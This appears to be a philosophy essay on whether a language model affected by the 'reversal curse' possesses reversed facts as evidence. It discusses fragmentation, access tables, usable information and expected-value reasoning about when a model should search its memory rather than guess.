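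Further training resembles Sara's years of therapy. If evidence must be easily available, then even if a little practice revealed that a model had stored reversed facts all along, it wouldn't follow that the model had them as evidence before the practice.

Feldman's view faces a further problem if a probe finds A in the hidden states while the model processes a reverse query, even though the model doesn't output A. The fact would then be active without being expressed. According to Perrine, Feldman suggests that people can sometimes think of a proposition without being conscious of it, though Perrine doubts that this is possible. If Feldman is right, an active but unexpressed fact might count as currently in mind.

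In their later paper, Feldman and Conee distinguish two positions that can disagree about fully blocked facts. Accessibilists hold that only things to which a person has some special access can justify a belief, while mentalists hold that anything in the person's mind can. If two models answered every question in the same way, but one had a fully blocked reversed association and the other had none, an accessibilist would have to treat them alike. A mentalist who counts whatever memory retains could say that they have different evidence. Feldman and Conee defend mentalism, but they think a mentalist can also count only conscious states, and a mentalist of that kind would treat the two models alike.

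This part of the disagreement is about the concept of evidence, so no experiment on the weights could settle it. On some accounts, it doesn't matter whether the association is missing or fully blocked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a version of Bayesianism on which people's evidence is the set of beliefs they are certain of. If a model's output probabilities measured its certainty, a model that gave the right name no more probability than a random one would not have the reversed fact as evidence, whether the fact was missing or blocked.

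### One proposition or two?

There is a serious objection to treating the reversed fact as separate from the forward one, as the discussion so far has done. "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne" are true in exactly the same circumstances, so they seem to express one proposition. If so, a model that has the forward fact as evidence already has the reversed one, however its weights are arranged. The woman on her way to the library is then a poor comparison, because "the library is closed" is a new proposition that she has yet to infer.

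The objection is strongest against Williamson. He argues that evidence consists of propositions, and that probability theory in effect assigns probabilities to truth-conditions, the circumstances in which a proposition is true. Two sentences with the same truth-conditions would then express the same evidence.

One reply is that whether a reasoner has a proposition as evidence depends partly on how the reasoner can use the information. If it depended on truth-conditions alone, all the truths of arithmetic would be one proposition, because they hold in every possible circumstance. Anyone who knew that 2 + 1 = 3 would then have every theorem as evidence. Feldman and Conee's beginner would already know which sentences follow from the one he was given, since that is a necessary truth too, but he clearly lacks something that the assistant has. McCain's account allows for such differences by making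 evidence available relative to a question.

The reply shows that sharing a proposition isn't sufficient, but it doesn't show that the model has no evidence when it receives the title. Most people can say at once which letter comes after R, but have to run through part of the alphabet to say which comes before it. We wouldn't say that they lack the evidence for the second answer, because the search takes only a moment. A model is in a similar position if it has 120 names to go through and room to write, but not if it must answer immediately or search 100,000 names.

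A defender of the objection could say that even this model has the evidence and merely fails to use it. That is a fair description of a model that could easily find the answer by thinking but replies without doing so, like Ray, who has good studies and doesn't consult them. It is less convincing if the reversed association is absent and the model has no chance to search for the answer, because nothing it could do with its forward facts in the time allowed would lead it from the title to the name. Saying that it ignored its evidence would suggest that it made an avoidable mistake.

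### The model's evidence and the engineer's

An engineer who can examine the model may have evidence that the model lacks. Beddor gives the example of a tree whose 52 rings are excellent evidence that it is 52 years old. Clara, who has never examined the tree or heard about it, doesn't have this evidence, but someone who cuts it down and counts the rings does. The tree contains the information throughout, but nobody would say that it has evidence of its own age.

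If a fact is externally recoverable from a model's weights, an engineer who recovers it, by trying candidate names or using a probe, gains evidence. The model doesn't gain evidence just because someone else could recover the fact. Similarly, if a brain scan could read Sara's memory of the rain, the technician would have evidence about the weather that day, but on most views Sara still wouldn't until the technician told her.

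On the wide view, a subject's evidence is whatever it has in mind or memory. If the weights contain a reversed association, the model and the engineer can both have the evidence. But if the reversed fact exists only as the result of running the engineer's procedure, it isn't the model's evidence, because that procedure isn't in the model's mind or memory.

The engineer's evidence also directly supports a different conclusion, that the training text probably linked a name with a title. Whether that person composed the work depends on whether the text was accurate, and the text about Uriah Hawthorne was fiction.

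An engineer can put the recovered name in the model's prompt. If the model can use the prompt as evidence at all, it then has the fact available, but it got the fact from the engineer. Similarly, if a friend tells the man at the party that the woman's name is Kowalska, the friend gives him evidence, but that doesn't settle whether he already had it.

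## Can evidence be available for one question and not for its reverse?

Someone who can spell "deny" may be unable to think of a four-letter English word that ends in "eny". Philosophers usually trace this puzzle to Lawrence Powers's "Knowledge by Deduction" (1978). Getting from the ending to the word is much harder than getting from the word to its ending, so the puzzle is a small human version of the reversal curse.

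In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) ask for an English word that ends in "mt". A reader who can't think of "dreamt" might still say "I knew that already" on hearing it. The reader had enough information to solve the puzzle from the start. Elga and Rayo explain the difficulty by arguing that information can be accessible, or immediately available, for one purpose and not for another. Solving the puzzle makes old information accessible for a new purpose. They doubt that the solver also learns anything new, but acknowledge that others disagree.

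Most accounts of evidence possession cover only whether a person has a piece of evidence. If Elga and Rayo are right, we also have to specify what the person needs it for.

### Access for a task

Elga and Rayo also compare memory to a telephone directory. In the early 1980s, hackers prized directories sorted by number. These had no extra listings, but they let a hacker who had only a number look up its owner's name and use it to gain that person's trust.

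Elga and Rayo's human example is Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. If someone asks how he knows her, he immediately says that she's the person in apartment 23-H, but he can't answer when asked who lives in 23-H. They describe him with an access table, which lists the situations he might face and the information he can use in each.

We can make a similar table for a model fine-tuned on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The table combines results from several models that learned such facts with the name first.

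| What the prompt contains | Can the model use the link between Hawthorne and the title? |
|---|---|
| The name, with a question about the person | Yes |
| The title, with a question about its composer | No |
| The title and four names to choose from | Usually |
| The title and the training sentence | Yes |

A simple statement of what Jack believes can't replace his access table. We would expect him to answer both questions if he believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, and neither if he doesn't. Even if he acquires the belief only on hearing her name, something about him must explain why he acquires it so quickly. The obvious explanation is that her name brings back a memory that the apartment number doesn't, which is again a claim about what he can access in which situation.

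Elga and Rayo write about information, which they allow to be false, and not specifically about evidence. Fleisher extends the approach to evidence in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*. He uses it to address the long-standing problem for Bayesians of how an observation scientists were already certain of can support a new theory.

An access table doesn't distinguish the absence account from the blocked-retrieval account. Elga and Rayo deliberately leave open how a thinker produces the information, and borrow an analogy from Rohit Parikh to explain why. A customer who wants a book quickly may not care whether the seller had it in a warehouse or printed it on demand. Likewise, the "No" in the second row above could mean either that the model has no reversed association or that it has one it can't use.

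### Stalnaker and logical omniscience

Elga and Rayo developed an idea that David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker proposed in the 1980s. As *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* explains, Stalnaker represents a person's beliefs as a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. On this view, a person believes exactly what is true in every world in the set.

This theory seems to imply that people have more beliefs than they do. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so anyone who believes one mathematical truth would believe them all. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. People would also believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Since a forward fact and its reversal are true in the same worlds, nobody could believe one without the other.

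Stalnaker's solution, called fragmentation, is to give one person several belief states, each of which guides behaviour in its own kind of situation. Jack's belief state for questions about Beatrice Ogden contains only worlds in which she lives in 23-H. His belief state for questions about the apartment also contains worlds in which someone else lives there. Elga and Rayo keep this structure but replace the sets of worlds with probabilities, so each situation in the access table has its own probabilities.

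Stalnaker also explains some apparent ignorance as ignorance about words. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* gives the example of someone who knows it's warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but says he doesn't know whether it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. These are the same temperature, so he is unsure only about the Fahrenheit scale. This explanation doesn't help much with the reversal curse, because GPT-3 could handle the names, titles and relations once the sentence was in its prompt.

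Another of Stalnaker's examples is closer to how a model works. A machine receives two whole numbers. One component detects whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together, their outputs determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine can't act on this until someone adds a third component that compares them. Stalnaker says the machine had the information about the sum only implicitly until then.

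*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* argues that this machine lacks a processing step, so we don't need to attribute several belief states to it. Likewise, the one-matrix model of the reversal curse has no step for reading down a column to get from B to A, which explains its failure without dividing its information into fragments.

### Do access tables explain anything?

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that fragments merely redescribe the failures they are supposed to explain. One rule is that people act on a belief whenever the fragment containing it is active. This is trivial if "active" just means that the fragment's beliefs are guiding what they do. To make the rule informative, we have to add conditions psychologists have discovered, such as how recently someone last recalled a memory and whether there is a cue. For example, someone who can't name the capital of Oregon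 may succeed after seeing "Sal_". Norby argues that these conditions then explain the behaviour, so we no longer need the fragments.

Elga and Rayo reply that a table can explain by identifying a pattern. If every question had its own row, the table would only list successes and failures. The rows should be broad enough to give a systematic description, but narrow enough to capture as much as possible of what the thinker would rationally do.

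In a table for the reversal curse, one row covers questions that give the item that came first in training, and another covers questions that give the item that came second. From these two rows we can predict how a fine-tuned model will answer thousands of questions it hasn't been asked yet, so the table does more than redescribe known answers. But it doesn't explain why the order of the training text matters. For that we need an account of how training changes the weights. Norby is right that the explanation lies in the mechanism, but this is a weaker criticism of Elga and Rayo than it seems, because they never meant their tables to describe mechanisms.

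Fragmentation also doesn't describe some failures well. Each row of the table must have coherent probabilities, so a thinker who can use the forward fact in a given situation should also be able to use everything that follows from it there. GPT-3's success with facts in its prompt fits this. Gemini 1.5 Flash fits less well, because it was much worse at reversing facts in its prompt when nonsense words replaced the names. The only reason to say that Gemini couldn't access the nonsense facts for that question is that it failed to answer correctly.

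Philosophers have raised the same problem about logic. Suppose a student can see that one formula entails a second and that the second entails a third, but can't see that the first entails the third. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* explains that coherent probabilities that reflect both easy steps must also reflect the hard one. Elga and Rayo could put the hard question in another row of their table, but Bjerring and Tang object that the student would still supposedly have the answer in some situation.

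Schwarz regards fragmentation as a crude simplification for a similar reason. People can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight, and fragmentation doesn't explain where the limit falls. He thinks the underlying problem is retrieving information in the format the task requires from a store that may be badly indexed. This fits the examples of Jack, the telephone book and the search through invented celebrities. It also suggests that we should ask how much work retrieval takes, which an access table doesn't show.

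### Usable information

Computer scientists have a measure that depends on the work a predictor can do. Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure, is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is the same in both directions and assumes that whoever makes the prediction has unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this ideal predictor with a limited set of predictors, called V. For predicting A from B, they define

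H_V(A | B) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[B](A) that any predictor f in V can achieve

I_V(B → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | B)

f[B](A) is the probability that the predictor f gives A after receiving B. H_V(A | B) is the lowest average of −log₂ f[B](A) that any predictor in V can achieve, and H_V(A) is the lowest average when the predictor receives nothing. The usable information that B provides about A, I_V(B → A), is H_V(A) − H_V(A | B), in bits. It can't be negative, because V must include the option of ignoring B. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

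Suppose 1,024 equally likely composers have each written one piece. Guessing the composer without any information has an average loss of 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Each title identifies one composer and each composer identifies one title, so both carry 10 bits of Shannon information about the other.

Now let V contain only a trained model that must answer immediately and predictors that ignore the question. Given a name, the model assigns the right title a probability of 0.99, but given a title, it assigns every name the same probability.

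| Predictors allowed | Usable information from name to title | Usable information from title to name |
|---|---|---|
| All possible functions | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| The model answering immediately | 9.99 bits | 0 bits |
| The model with time to check every name | 9.99 bits | 9.99 bits |

In the last row, the model recalls the title for each name and combines the results by Bayes' rule. The figure assumes that the model spreads the remaining 0.01 of probability evenly over the wrong titles. This search adds 9.99 bits of usable information from title to name, but no Shannon information.

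Xu and colleagues regard this as a strength of their measure. In Shannon's theory, processing a message can't increase the information it carries about anything else. But someone who intercepts an enemy's encrypted messages learns almost nothing about the enemy's plans until the messages are decrypted. A reader with unlimited computing power would learn just as much from the encrypted messages as from the decrypted ones. Xu and colleagues also use one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, to show that there can be much more usable information in one direction than in the other.

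*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to the internal representations of learning systems. A representation can contain a lot of information in a complicated form that a simple predictor can't use. This is one reason a linear probe can fail to detect a fact that a model has stored.

The result depends largely on the choice of V. The set of all functions includes a lookup table from each title to its composer, so the first row would show 10 bits in both directions even if the model had never trained on these facts. The zero in the second row, like the "No" in the access table, could mean that the reversed association is either missing or inactive.

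*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for a single case. Unlike the average, it can be negative, which means the predictor would have done better to ignore the input. This could have happened to Gemini when it avoided the right names after practising on other celebrities. If a description lowered the probability of the right answer among four names from 25% to 1%, it would have provided about −4.6 bits.

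### Which medicine caused the symptom?

Usable information measures what a predictor can do, but not whether the effort is worthwhile. Suppose a patient has taken five medicines and developed symptom S. A model learned during training that medicine M causes S and that the other four don't. It must now identify which medicine is responsible, but it can't recall M from S. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 2.

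A guess has a 20% chance of being right, so its expected value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4. The model could instead recall the effects of each medicine in turn and look for S. If this leads to the right answer 95% of the time, its expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 2 = 9.4, before subtracting a penalty for each of the five recalls. Checking is therefore better than guessing as long as the penalty is less than 1.8 points per recall.

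(The 95% applies to the final answer. If each recall had a 95% chance of being right independently of the others, all five would be right only 77% of the time. If any mistake spoiled the answer, the check would be worth about 7.3 before costs.)

The penalty for each recall matters more when there are more candidates. Suppose the model loses 0.01 points per recall, stops when it finds a match, and can decline to answer for 0 points. The last row is for a model that has no list and must think of candidates itself. It has a 20% chance of thinking of M within 300 attempts, and it declines if it doesn't.

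| Candidates | Average number of recalls | Cost | Expected value of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 medicines | 3 | 0.03 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 medicines | About 500 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 2,000 medicines | About 1,000 | 10 | −0.6 |
| No list | About 270 | 2.7 | −0.8 |

These figures overstate how well the longer searches work. They use the same 95% accuracy once M is among the candidates, however long the list is, but a longer list gives the model more chances to match S to the wrong medicine.

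### Which probabilities should the model act on?

The model can't follow what standard Bayesian decision theory recommends, because it can't identify which of the five names to say. Under that theory, a perfectly coherent reasoner who knows that M causes S, and that the other four don't, is certain that the answer is M and should say "M" immediately, without checking.

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) discusses a similar case. Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon, which is seconds away. Watson then learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. It would obviously be reasonable for him to look at it. But the standard theory usually represents him as certain of every logical truth, which means he already knows the answer and gains nothing from the note.

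Elga and Rayo propose that people should act on the probabilities in the access table's row for their situation. This answers the complaint that such tables don't guide action. Watson's row leaves the solution uncertain, so he should look for it. The model's row gives each medicine 20%, so it should recall what each of the five causes if doing so takes little computation. Once it recalls that M causes S, its situation changes, and M is by far the most likely answer in the new row.

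Watson's note comes from outside, while the model would be searching its own weights. But Elga and Rayo also apply the rule of maximising expected value to decisions about what to think about next, so searching memory counts as an option too. To compare searching with guessing, the model needs a rough estimate of how reliable the search is and how much computation it takes, and that estimate has to be accessible when the question arrives. The comparison doesn't require access to which medicine the search will find.

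This gives us a reasonable way to judge the model by what it could have found. If we deduct 0.1 points for each recall, the check is worth 8.9 points and a guess 0.4. A model that can tell this and still guesses has made a mistake, even if it didn't already have the reversed fact as evidence. If we deduct 2 points for each recall, the check is worth −0.6, which is less than a guess, so the model is right to guess even though five recalls would probably have revealed the answer.

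We shouldn't go further and define a model's evidence as whatever is worth the effort of finding. If a right answer were worth 1,000 points instead of 10, the model should be willing to put much more effort into searching, but it would be odd to say that the higher reward had given it more evidence about the medicine before it had recalled anything. The reward affects whether the model should search, while the evidence a search can make available in time depends on the length of the list, the speed and accuracy of recall, and how much room the model has to think.

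A model could also be wrong about its own abilities. Suppose that checking the five medicines would give the right answer 95% of the time, but all the information the model can access suggests that checking would be no better than guessing. By Elga and Rayo's rule, it should guess. Guessing is still a bad choice by the standards of anyone who has measured the model's recall, but the criticism belongs mainly to the developers, who could have trained the model to check.
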